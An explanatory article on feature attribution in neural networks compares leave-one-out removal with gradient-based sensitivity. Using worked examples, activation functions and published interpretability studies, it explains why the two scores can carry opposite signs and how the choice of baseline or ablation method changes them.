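# Leave-one-out removal and gradient sensitivity as attribution methods, and why their signs can disagree

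## What do removal and gradient methods measure, and what do their signs mean?

Attribution methods divide the credit for a model's output among the things that went into producing it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that users ask which features mattered, and by how much. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers input features, such as pixels or words, but also training examples and internal components such as neurons. Attribution methods can also score the members of an ensemble, a group of models that produce an answer jointly. Here, "contributor" means any of these.

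Leave-one-out removal scores a contributor by taking it away, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the output before and after. Gradient sensitivity leaves the contributor in place and measures how fast the output would change if the contributor grew slightly. Both methods give a positive or negative score, and their scores for the same contributor in the same model can have opposite signs.

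*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person whose capital in ten years will be C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments made today. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds $1.05 to the final capital if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second. If the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, removing the first would lower the final capital by $105,000, and removing the second would lower it by $10,000 (the paper misprints this last figure as $1,000). The first investment therefore contributes most of the final capital, even though the next dollar would earn more in the second.

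The same two operations can be applied to a word in a neural network's input. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave the language model GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the model continued with "barking". The removal method scores the word "dog" by setting the numbers that represent it to zero and measuring how much the score for "barking" falls or rises. The gradient method computes how the score for "barking" would respond to slight changes in those numbers.

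### The measures

Write F for the output, x for the contributor's present level, and b for its baseline, the value that stands for its absence. Zero and the average over the data are common baselines, and the choice between them can change the sign of the result. With all other contributors held fixed, the removal effect is

R = F(with) − F(without) = F(x) − F(b).

A negative R means that the contributor's presence lowers the output. Whether that is bad depends on what F measures.

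The gradient g is the slope of F at the current value of x, defined as the limit of [F(x + ε) − F(x)] / ε as ε shrinks to zero. Covert and Lee (2022) give this definition in their lecture slides, *Propagation-based explanations*, and warn that this sensitivity is not necessarily connected to removal.

The third measure connects the other two. Near x, the function F looks like a straight line with slope g. Follow that line from x all the way to the baseline and it gives F(b) ≈ F(x) + g(b − x). Rearranging,

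F(x) − F(b) ≈ g(x − b).

The right-hand side, gradient times difference, is the first-order estimate of the removal effect. With a baseline of zero it becomes gx, which the literature calls "gradient times input". Like R, it is in units of output. The gradient alone is in units of output per unit of contributor, which suggests that its sign may mean something different from the sign of R.

### Origins and costs

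Removal is the older idea. Zhang and colleagues trace leave-one-out back to 1982 work in statistics that left out data points. For neural networks, the usual starting point is *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". This technique is called occlusion. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky applied it to text by setting hidden units or single dimensions of a word's representation to zero, and by erasing whole words. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) gives a single description that covers 26 removal methods.

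Gradient attribution in deep learning goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. The paper applies this idea to a deep network by approximating the network with a linear function near one image. The weights of that approximation are the gradients. The paper's "saliency map" displays their absolute values, so it shows where the classifier is sensitive but not in which direction. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) improved the maps by multiplying the gradient g by the input x. It describes the product as an approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Strictly, the approximation of that change is −gx, while gx estimates the output with the input minus the output without it.

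Gradients became popular largely because they need little computation. A forward pass runs the model once from input to output. Removal needs one extra forward pass for every contributor, so removing one pixel at a time from a 224 by 224 image, the size Zeiler and Fergus used, would take 50,176 extra passes. Removing larger patches reduces the number, but Ancona and colleagues mention removal methods that take hours on a single image. A backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back towards the input and gives the gradients for all contributors at once. The difference is even larger when the contributors are training examples, because leaving one out means training the model again. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing outputs back to training data, checks its estimates against real removals of just 50 examples. With 50 random seeds to average out noise, this took 2,550 training runs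 of a small language model.

Gradient times input is still used. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attribution patterns, uses it by default. One of the paper's two stated reasons is that the method needs a single forward and backward pass per sample.

Removal applies more widely than gradients. Covert and Lee point out that it works on any model, including decision trees, and on discrete inputs. A gradient requires a differentiable model and an input for which a small change makes sense. If a feature can only be 0, 1 or 2, the gradient describes the effect of changes that never happen.

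### The simplest sign disagreement

For F = 2x, with x = −3 and b = 0, the gradient is +2 everywhere. The output is −6 with the contributor and 0 without it, so the removal effect is −6. The gradient times the difference is also −6, since 2 × (−3 − 0) = −6.

The positive gradient and the negative removal effect are both correct because they measure different things. The gradient of +2 is a slope, which means that raising x from −3 would raise the output. The removal effect of −6 is the contribution of x, which means that the output is 6 lower with x at −3 than it would be with x at 0.

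For any straight-line function F = wx + c, the removal effect R equals the gradient g times the contributor's difference from its baseline b: R = w(x − b) = g(x − b). The gradient and the removal effect have the same sign when the contributor is above its baseline and opposite signs when it is below. Ancona and colleagues prove more broadly that removal, gradient times input and three related methods all give the same attributions on linear models.

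Contributors below their baseline are common. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average image from every photograph before training, so a pixel darker than average enters the network as a negative number. If such a pixel has a positive gradient, it matches the example above, because brightening it would raise the class score, while its darkness relative to an average pixel holds the score down. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, produced this effect deliberately. They generated data from the formula Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, trained a small network on 2,000 cases, and examined the attribution scores on 1,000 test cases. The gradient for X₁ was close to +1 throughout. But X₁ was drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so it is negative, and lowers Y, in about half of all cases. Gradient times input, on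 the same network, recovered the spread of positive and negative contributions that the formula implies.

The distinction between the gradient and gradient times input is easy to forget for contributors that can never fall below a baseline of zero, because the two share a sign whenever the contributor is present. Shrikumar and colleagues worked with DNA, where the input is 1 for the letter present at a position and 0 for the other three, so gradient times input equals the gradient for the letter present. Other contributors, such as members of an ensemble, have a positive weight when present and a weight of zero when absent. Their gradient times input is the gradient multiplied by that weight, which changes its size but not its sign.

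The sign of a raw gradient also depends on how the quantity is recorded, which is another reason not to judge a contributor by it. Suppose someone records the quantity in the example as a shortfall, z = −x, just as a balance of −$3 can be recorded as a debt of $3. The function is now F = −2z with z = 3, so the gradient changes from 2 to −2. The removal effect is still −6, and so is gradient times difference, (−2) × 3.

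Researchers have displayed negative gradients as negative contributions. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, knew of no formal justification for this practice. They proved that the sign of a gradient averaged over a range of inputs can depend on the width of the range, so it need not match the sign of the contribution. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly distinguishes the sign of a finished attribution, which has a clear meaning, from the sign of a gradient at one evaluation point, which is a property of that point.

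Ancona and colleagues call the two kinds of score local and global. Plainer terms are "sensitivity" and "contribution". A sensitivity shows which way to move a contributor from its current level. A contribution measures how that level has changed the output, compared with the contributor's absence. R should therefore be compared with g(x − b), since both measure contribution. The two are always equal on a linear model, so if their signs differ, F must be nonlinear somewhere between b and x.

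### Reversed conventions

The sign of a removal effect depends on how the score is computed, so it helps to check the calculation before attributing the sign to the model. The sign reverses, without any change to the model, if the subtraction is done in the other order ("without minus with") or if F is a loss, a measure of error that falls as the model does better. Either reversal alone gives a helpful contributor a negative score, and the two together cancel.

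In most recent papers, a positive score means "helpful", though the papers define the score differently. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) scores each component of an AI agent's record of work by the average log-likelihood of the behaviour in question with the component, minus the average without it. This is R as defined above, with no reversals. *LoRIF* has both reversals, so a positive score predicts that the loss will rise after removal.

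Li and colleagues define the importance of a word as (S − S′) / S, averaged over examples, where S scores the correct label with the word present and S′ scores it with the word erased. They call S a log-likelihood, but their formula for it has a minus sign in front, which makes it a loss. This slip does not affect the importance, because dividing by S cancels the sign. The printed order of subtraction, however, does not match the reported results. The printed formula equals 1 − S′/S, which cannot exceed 1 because S and S′ have the same sign, yet the paper reports an importance of 104 for "masterpiece". The tables must therefore use (S′ − S) / S, under which 104 means that erasing the word multiplied the loss by about 105. The negative entries also fit this reading, since the reversed formula cannot go below −1 and the lowest value listed is −0.90. For example, "bonehead" scores −0.82 in "the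 smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review that the model recognised better with the word erased. Applying the formula as printed would give both words the opposite sign.

Heatmaps carry the same risk because their conventions differ. Ancona and colleagues describe the usual heatmap as red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it. In the occlusion maps in the appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on locating the image regions behind a classifier's decision, blue marks regions that are evidence for "tiger cat", because covering them lowers that class's score. Zeiler and Fergus plotted F(without) itself, with no subtraction, so low values on their maps mark the regions that matter.

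### Contributors that are vectors

So far x has been a single number. A language model represents a word as a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, called its embedding. The output of an attention head, a part of the network that carries information from one word's position to another, is also a list. Removal still gives a single number R, because we can replace the whole list with a baseline list. The gradient becomes a list with one slope per entry, so it has no single sign until we choose a direction in which to change x.

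*Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) describes three common ways to reduce the gradient to one score: its norm (overall size), the sum of its entries, and its dot product with the embedding, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For an embedding of (1, −2) and a gradient of (1, 2), the norm is √5 ≈ 2.24, the sum is +3, and the dot product is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3. If F is linear with a baseline of zero, the removal effect is also −3.

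A norm is never negative, so it cannot show that a word lowered the model's score. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, demonstrate this with a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. All the methods they compared gave the word "questionable" a large weight, but only gradient times input and the perturbation method LIME marked the weight as negative. Yin and Neubig left gradient norms out of their experiment with human readers, partly because norms carry no information about direction. Simonyan and colleagues had earlier reduced the three values for each colour pixel to one by keeping only the largest magnitude, which also discards the sign.

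The sign of the sum is the sign of the change in F when every entry of the embedding rises by the same small amount. Since the entries have no individual meaning, there is little reason to care about that direction. The dot product is better motivated. Let e be the embedding and b its baseline, and give the model b + s(e − b), so that the word is absent at s = 0 and fully present at s = 1. The slope of F with respect to s, at s = 1, is the dot product of the gradient with e − b, which is gradient times difference again. Because s = 1 is always above the baseline s = 0, the clash in F = 2x cannot arise. If the slope still has the opposite sign to R, the cause is how F changes as s goes from 0 to 1.

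## How can a contributor help at the margin yet do harm by being present?

Suppose a contributor grows gradually from being absent to its present level. If the output falls and then partly recovers, the contributor has a positive slope but a negative total effect. Slightly more of the contributor would raise the output, but the output is still lower than it would be if the contributor were absent. If the contributor is above its baseline and the output has no sudden jumps, such a dip is the only way to get this combination.

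### The path identity

As before, F is the output, x the contributor's present level and b its baseline. Write d = x − b for the difference. The removal path consists of the levels b + td, with t running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). By the chain rule, the output changes along this path at the rate d × F′(b + td). Adding up the changes from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change, which is the removal effect:

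R = F(x) − F(b) = d ∫₀¹ F′(b + td) dt.

The integral is the average slope of F between b and x, so R is d times the average slope. Gradient times difference, gd, is d times the slope at x, the end of the path. R and gd therefore have opposite signs exactly when the average slope and the slope at x do. For a contributor that is a vector, such as a word's embedding, the product d × F′ becomes a dot product and the rest of the argument stays the same.

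Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, built the method of integrated gradients on this identity. They also point out that if only one input differs from its baseline, that input must receive the whole change in output. The identity still holds if the function has corners, like those of the ReLU function max(0, z) found in many networks, but it can fail if the function has jumps. A decision tree's output is flat between jumps, so its slope is zero wherever it is defined, and the integral is zero whatever the removal effect is.

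Now take d positive, g positive and R negative. The average slope between b and x is then negative, so F must fall somewhere between them, but at x it is rising. The lowest output therefore lies strictly between absence and presence. Adding a little of the contributor or removing it altogether will raise the output, while cutting it back slightly will lower it.

Researchers can look for a dip by measuring the output with the contributor at intermediate levels. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) does this for attention heads, using a multiplier that is 0 when certain of a head's connections are cut and 1 when the head works normally. The paper tests eight values from 0 to 3 to see whether the effect changes steadily. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) scales down one component of a Llama model's weights and measures accuracy on GSM8K, a set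 of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 46.8% with the component at half strength to 53.9% at three quarters and 57.8% at full strength, with no dip in this range. The gains seem to shrink as the component approaches full strength (7.1 points, then 3.9), but each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the difference between the gains could be noise.

### A quadratic example

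Let the contributor's level be a weight w with a baseline of 0, and let the output be F(w) = w² − 1.2w. The slope is 2w − 1.2. Since F(0) = 0, the removal effect at each level equals the output there.

| w | Output and removal effect | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.27 | −0.6 |
| 0.6 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.20 | +0.8 |
| 1.2 | 0 | +1.2 |

At w = 1 the gradient is +0.8 and the removal effect is −0.2. The slope rises linearly from −1.2 to +0.8, so its average is −0.2, as the identity requires. The two measures disagree only for weights between 0.6 and 1.2. Below 0.6 the contributor does harm and adding more increases it. Above 1.2 its total effect is positive. For any quadratic that starts by falling and later turns up, the disagreement begins at the turning point and ends at twice that distance from the baseline.

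The gradient at w = 1 cannot reveal the dip, but the curvature can. Expanding F around x as far as the second derivative gives F(b) ≈ F(x) − gd + ½F″d², and therefore

R ≈ gd − ½F″d².

Here F″ = 2 and d = 1, so the estimate is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. It is exact because the third and higher derivatives of a quadratic are zero.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the same expansion to check gradient-based estimates inside language models. They subtract in the opposite order, so their effect is −R. Their reliability score divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the first-order estimate, |½F″d²| / |gd| in the notation used here. A score near 1 means curvature could change the estimate's size or sign. In the example, the score is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

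A high score does not prove that the gradient has the wrong sign, because the score does not depend on the direction of the curvature. The function 2.8w − w² also has a gradient of +0.8 at w = 1 and a score of 1.25, but its removal effect is +1.8. Here the curvature makes the gradient smaller than the removal effect, but both are positive.

A bound on the curvature can guarantee that the signs agree. If |F″| is at most M everywhere on the path, the slope at position t differs from the end slope g by at most M|d|(1 − t), which averages to ½M|d| over the path. So if |g| is larger than ½M|d|, the average slope has the same sign as g, and gd has the same sign as R. In the example, this would need a gradient above 1. The condition is easier to meet when the contributor is close to its baseline, because |d| is then small.

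In the quadratic, averaging the slope over part of the path can also give either sign, depending on how much of the path is included. The average slope over the last fraction s of the path is 0.8 − s, which is positive for s below 0.8, zero at s = 0.8 and −0.2 for the whole path. As Mehrpanah and colleagues point out, such an average changes continuously with the width of the range, so if it is positive at one width and negative at another, it is exactly zero at some width in between.

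### Which shapes allow which disagreement

The combination in the quadratic example cannot occur on a concave path, where the slope never increases. The slope at the end of such a path is its smallest, so the average slope is at least as large and R ≥ gd. If gd is positive, R must be positive too.

The same conclusion holds for any path with a single peak, concave or not. Such a path rises to its peak and never rises again. If the output is still rising at x, then x comes before the peak, so the output has not fallen on the way there and R is positive.

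A contributor can also help by being present yet do harm at the margin. Take 1.2w − w² at w = 1, the negative of the first example. The gradient is −0.8 and the removal effect is +0.2. The output peaks at w = 0.6, so the contributor is useful but there is too much of it. Removing it because the gradient is negative would lower the output by 0.2, while reducing w to 0.6 would raise the output by 0.16.

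Turning these arguments upside down covers the remaining shapes:

| Output from absence to presence | gd > 0 but R < 0 | gd < 0 but R > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Impossible | Impossible |
| Never falls, or never rises | Impossible | Impossible |
| Concave, or with a single peak | Impossible | Possible |
| Convex, or with a single dip | Possible | Impossible |

The table uses gd instead of g so it also covers contributors below their baseline. A path with several bends can produce either kind of disagreement, depending on where x falls.

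If a contributor has diminishing (concave) returns, each addition of it does less good than the one before. A positive gd is then reliable evidence that its presence helps, but a negative gd is weak evidence about whether to remove it. With increasing returns, a negative gd is reliable evidence that its presence does harm, but a positive gd is weak evidence about whether to keep it.

### Suppressing a better substitute

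A dip needs a cause, and one candidate is a contributor that holds back something better than itself. Let

F(a) = a + max(0, 1.5 − 2a).

The first term is what the contributor adds. The second is a substitute that produces 1.5 when the contributor is absent, loses two units for every unit of the contributor, and shuts off at a = 0.75. At a = 1 the output is 1 and the gradient is +1, because the substitute is already off and increasing the contributor only raises the output. Without the contributor, the substitute would come back and the output would be 1.5, so the removal effect is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The path identity gives the same number, because the slope is −1 over the first three quarters of the path and +1 over the last quarter, which averages to −0.5.

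No measurement near a = 1 could reveal the substitute. The simpler function F(a) = a has the same output, gradient and higher derivatives there, yet its removal effect is +1. The second-order formula also fails, giving +1 for both functions, because all the curvature is at the corner at a = 0.75.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for parts of a language model. A fully dormant backup can have the same activation, the same derivative and the same effect when removed on its own as a part that does nothing. The two differ only once the part that the backup would replace is removed.

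A well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small shows how some components can compensate for the removal of others. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model produce "Mary". The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" has a score of 2.57, and removing the three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The backups substitute for the removed heads but do not do the job better, as they would need to for the signs to disagree.

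Language models sometimes overcompensate for a lost component. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the outputs of single attention heads with outputs computed on unrelated text. They compared the resulting change in the correct next word's score with the head's "direct effect", the amount the head itself adds to that score. Later parts of the model usually made up some of the loss. On some words they more than made up for it, so the correct word scored higher with the head's output replaced.

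The gradient and removal may still agree in these cases, because the direct effect leaves out how later parts respond to the head, while the full gradient includes those responses, at least for small changes. In Rushing and Nanda's example, one component adds x to a score and a later one reacts by subtracting 0.7x. The direct effect is x, but the gradient is 0.3 and the removal effect with a baseline of zero is 0.3x. If the later component subtracts 1.2x instead, the direct effect is still positive for positive x, but the gradient and the removal effect are both negative. For positive x, a proportional response therefore cannot make the gradient and the removal effect differ in sign, however strong it is. For their signs to differ, the substitute has to respond unevenly, as in the formula above, where it switches off at 0.75.

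Researchers disagree about whether real backups behave like switches. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu tested this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), using four chat models that judged statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict, set the true-or-false signal in those neurons to several strengths, and measured how later units responded. A unit that switches on should stay at its resting level until the signal drops far enough, while a unit that responds in proportion should give a straight line when its response is plotted against signal strength.

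Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses of later units changed linearly with the strength of the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal, but less so as it weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at strengths left out of the fit, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. In the GPT-2 circuit that Gong and colleagues studied, seven of the ten heads that could be tested also responded linearly. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that what looks like a backup becoming active is usually a unit opposing the signal less.

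If that is right, suppressed substitutes should seldom reverse the sign within the range of signals that a model normally encounters. Outside that range, the response is no longer linear. Setting a neuron to zero, a common way of removing it, can push the signal outside the range because the experimenter does not choose how much the signal changes. The evidence for linearity also comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and three of the ten GPT-2 heads did not fit the pattern.

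Rushing and Nanda describe another kind of compensation, which needs no backup at all. Before producing its scores, a language model divides its internal state by a measure of the state's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S is the divisor before removal and S′ the divisor after, the change in the correct word's score is

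(S/S′ − 1) × (original score) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

Suppose the original score is 20 and the head's direct effect is 0.3, and that removing the head takes this effect to zero and makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 20 − 1.02 × 0.3 = +0.094, so it rises even though the head was adding to it. For the head they examined most closely, they looked at the words where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above 1 for all of these words when they set the head's output to zero, and for about 91% of them when they used output from unrelated text instead. The division is not linear, so the gradient captures only part of this rescaling. A similar effect occurs in ensembles when renormalisation shifts a dropped member's weight to the remaining members.

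### Fixed costs and rising returns

A dip can also come from a fixed loss that precedes any benefit. Suppose a shop costs $5,000 a month to keep open and earns 0.02n² dollars a month from n customers, because each customer brings in others. With 300 customers it earns $1,800 and loses $3,200, so its owner would be better off without it. Yet one more customer would add about $12, and with 500 customers the shop would break even.

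Gradient times difference is 12 × 300 = $3,600, while the removal effect is −$3,200. The fixed cost accounts for $5,000 of the $6,800 gap. It is a jump that occurs when the shop opens, so the gradient doesn't include it at any point, and it has to be added to the integral in the path identity. The other $1,800 comes from curvature, because the 300th customer is worth $12 but the average customer is worth only $6. If every customer were worth $12, the $1,800 would disappear, but the fixed cost alone would still reverse the sign.

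### A dip inside a common activation function

No rival component or fixed cost is needed if a network's own building blocks contain a dip. The GELU activation function, which GPT-2 and the Pythia models apply inside their neurons, is

GELU(z) = zΦ(z),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. For large positive z the function is close to z, and for very negative z it is close to 0. In between it drops to about −0.17 near z = −0.75 and then climbs. Its slope is Φ(z) + zφ(z), with φ the height of the bell curve. Taking zero as the baseline gives these values:

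| z | Removal effect | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.154 | +0.133 | −0.066 |
| −1.5 | −0.100 | −0.127 | +0.191 |

At z = −0.5, the raw gradient and the removal effect have opposite signs because the input is below its baseline, as in F = 2x at x = −3. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects the sign.

At z = −1.5, multiplying the gradient by the input gives the wrong sign. As z goes from 0 to −1.5, the output falls to −0.17 and then recovers to −0.10, so x lies past a dip. The raw gradient has the same sign as the removal effect here, but only because two sign reversals cancel, one from the negative input and one from the dip. Multiplying by the input undoes only the first reversal, so the one from the dip remains.

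For every negative input, one version of the gradient disagrees with removal. Between −0.75 and 0 it is the raw gradient, and below −0.75 it is gradient times input. For positive inputs all three measures agree. So neither version is always safer, even for a single neuron with a single input. The disagreements are small in absolute terms, since the function never falls below −0.17. If the neuron's output lowers the model's score instead of raising it, all the signs flip and the disagreement remains.

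ReLU has no such dip because it never falls as its input rises, so gradient times input cannot have the opposite sign to removal for a single ReLU neuron. Several ReLU neurons together can still create a dip, as the max(0, 1.5 − 2a) term did above.

### Why interaction is not enough

Interaction between contributors is a tempting explanation for sign disagreements, because removal changes the conditions under which the others work. But interaction alone cannot cause one. The reason comes from cooperative game theory, where v(S) stands for the output when exactly the contributors in the set S are present. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended such a function to partial presence. Give each contributor a level xᵢ between 0 and 1, and let

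f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ v(S) × (product of xᵢ for i in S) × (product of 1 − xᵢ for i outside S),

where the sum runs over all sets S. This is the expected output when each contributor joins independently with probability xᵢ. When every level is 0 or 1, f equals v. As *Submodular Functions* (2009) explains, f is the only function that matches v in this way and is linear in each level while the others stay fixed.

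Because f is linear in xᵢ, its derivative with respect to xᵢ equals its value with contributor i fully present (xᵢ = 1) minus its value with i absent (xᵢ = 0), with the other levels held fixed. *Continuous Submodular Function Maximization* (2020) states this identity. When all the other levels are 1, the derivative is v(everyone) − v(everyone except i), which is exactly the removal effect, however strongly the contributors interact. *Unconstrained Submodular Maximization with Constant Adaptive Complexity* (2018) concludes that anyone who can evaluate f can also get its derivatives, with one subtraction each.

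*An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) gives an example with strong interaction. Let contributor i succeed with probability pᵢ, and let the output be the probability that at least one contributor succeeds. The extension is 1 − ∏(1 − pⱼxⱼ). With success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the output is 0.99 with all three present and 0.90 without the first, so the first contributor's removal effect is 0.09. Its gradient is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.09. The removal effect and gradient are equal even though interaction has reduced the contributor's effect to a tenth of the 0.9 it would add on its own.

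The equality holds only if both measures keep the other contributors at the same levels. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expresses the derivative with all levels set to t as contributor i's average effect over the possible sets of other contributors, each of which joins with probability t. At t = 1, all the others are present, so the average equals the leave-one-out value. At lower values of t, the sign can change. For example, if two contributors each add 1 alone but produce −1 together, then f = x + y − 3xy. The gradient for x is −2 when y is fully present, which matches its leave-one-out value, and +1 when y is absent. Shapley values average the derivative over all values of t.

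Interaction matters when several contributors move together. Suppose each of two contributors lowers the output by 1 on its own, but together they lower it by only 0.5, so that f = −x − y + 1.5xy. With both fully present, removing either one lowers the output by 0.5, and each has a gradient of +0.5. But if we treat the pair as one contributor with a common level t, the output is −2t + 1.5t². At t = 1 the gradient is +1, yet removing the pair raises the output by 0.5, so its removal effect is −0.5. The interaction term 1.5xy has become the curvature term 1.5t². A word embedding or the output of an attention head is such a group, because removing it sets many entries to their baselines at once.

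Owen's extension treats a half-present word as one that appears half of the time, whereas a gradient method scales the word's embedding and passes the result through the model. The two agree only when every contributor is fully present or fully absent. For the quadratic w² − 1.2w, Owen's extension is the straight line −0.2w, which has the same values at w = 0 and w = 1 but no dip between them. A sign disagreement therefore depends on how the network responds to intermediate levels of presence, which leave-one-out removal does not test.

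### Saturation

A more familiar problem is that the gradient can be zero even when the contributor matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, but the removal effect is 1. The integrated gradient is also 1, because the average slope over the path is ½ and d = 2. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) repeats the example but gives the integrated gradient as 2, which is wrong because the slope is 1 over only half of the path.

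Saturation can occur without a dip. The output in this example never falls along the path, so the gradient is zero rather than opposite in sign to the removal effect. A user who sees a zero gradient has reason to look further back along the path, but a positive gradient looks valid even when the output dipped earlier.

In practice, a saturated output is rarely completely flat, and even a slight slope can produce a nominal sign disagreement. If we subtract 0.01x from the function above, the removal effect at x = 2 is 0.98 and gradient times difference is −0.02. The signs differ only because the output has fallen from its peak of 0.99 to 0.98. An input can also lie far past the range where the output changes most. When Walker and colleagues brightened one photograph from black to its normal appearance, the classifier's score rose from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path. When gradient times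 difference is tiny beside the removal effect, its sign is weak evidence of anything. In the quadratic example, it was four times as large as the removal effect, so rounding or a slight slope could not explain the disagreement.

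## Does the sign depend on how absence and the outcome are defined?

The sign of the removal effect, R = F(x) − F(b), can change with the baseline b used to represent absence, even if F has no dip. It can also change with the outcome F, because a contributor can raise a class's score while lowering its probability. The gradient depends on F but not on b.

### Moving the baseline

Suppose a linear model adds 2 points to a credit score for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. The applicant's income adds 80 points compared with no income, but subtracts 30 points compared with an average income of $55,000. The gradient is +2 points per $1,000 in both cases. In general, the removal effect R = w(x − b) changes sign when the baseline b moves past the input x, while the gradient stays at w.

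Both removal effects are correct. An applicant who wants to know why the score is lower than most people's needs average income as the baseline, while someone who wants to know how much of the score comes from income needs zero. Gradient times difference also gives +80 and −30, so its agreement with removal isn't evidence that the baseline suits the question. With average income as the baseline, both measures would be zero for an applicant who earned the average, however heavily the model relied on income.

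### Ways to remove a contributor

Few models can run with an input or part of the network missing, so researchers have to decide what to put in its place.

| Method | What takes the contributor's place | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing: the system runs, or trains again, without it | What happens if we do without it? |
| Zero ablation | Zero | What does its whole output add? |
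| Mean ablation | Its average over some reference data | What does its departure from the average add? |
| Resample ablation or activation patching | Its value on another input, random or deliberately contrasting | What changes if it behaves as it did there? |
| Conditional sampling | Values that are plausible given the other contributors, with the outputs averaged | What does it add that the others do not already reveal? |
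| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the lowest loss on the task | How well could the model do with no information from it? |

A member of an ensemble is the simplest thing to delete, although the other members' weights may then need rescaling. Deleting an input feature usually means training a second model without it.

The income example also applies to the difference between zero and mean ablation. A component's output on a given input is its average μ plus a deviation δ. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, points out that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ. If the rest of the model responds linearly with weight w, the removal effects are w(μ + δ) and wδ. With w = 1, μ = 3 and δ = −1, the effects are +2 and −1. Their signs differ because the component's output is above zero but below its average.

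*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. The mean can be just as arbitrary. Suppose F = x² and a contributor takes the values −3, 1 and 2 equally often, so its mean is 0, a value it never takes. At x = 1, mean ablation and resampling give R opposite signs. Mean ablation gives R = 1 − 0 = +1, while resampling gives an average output of (9 + 1 + 4)/3 ≈ 4.7, so R ≈ −3.7.

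### Zero against mean in language models

In many models, it makes little difference whether absence means setting a unit to zero or to a mean activation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested language models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences after applying each method to the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical rule. The drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the seven models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The five models had mean activations very close to zero, so the two baselines were nearly the same, whereas GPT-2's means were often well away from zero. This matches the formulas, in which the two effects differ by wμ.

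*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five attention heads as important for GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, and these also passed this check. Zeroing them reduced performance by 40.6%, and replacing them with their means reduced it by 36.3%. The gap between the two is smaller than the variation between samples of the data.

In contrast, a 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, found that the sign did depend on how absence was defined. The experiment looked for the attention head that drives a feature in the same layer, one that becomes active when a word or phrase repeats. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, far more than zeroing any other head did. Replacing head 3's output with its mean (mean ablation) raised the activation by 7%. The removal effect therefore changed from positive to negative, and head 3 no longer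 appeared to drive the feature. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14% rise from head 2, which had almost no effect when zeroed. The experiment covered one feature in one layer, so it shows that a reversal can happen but not how often.

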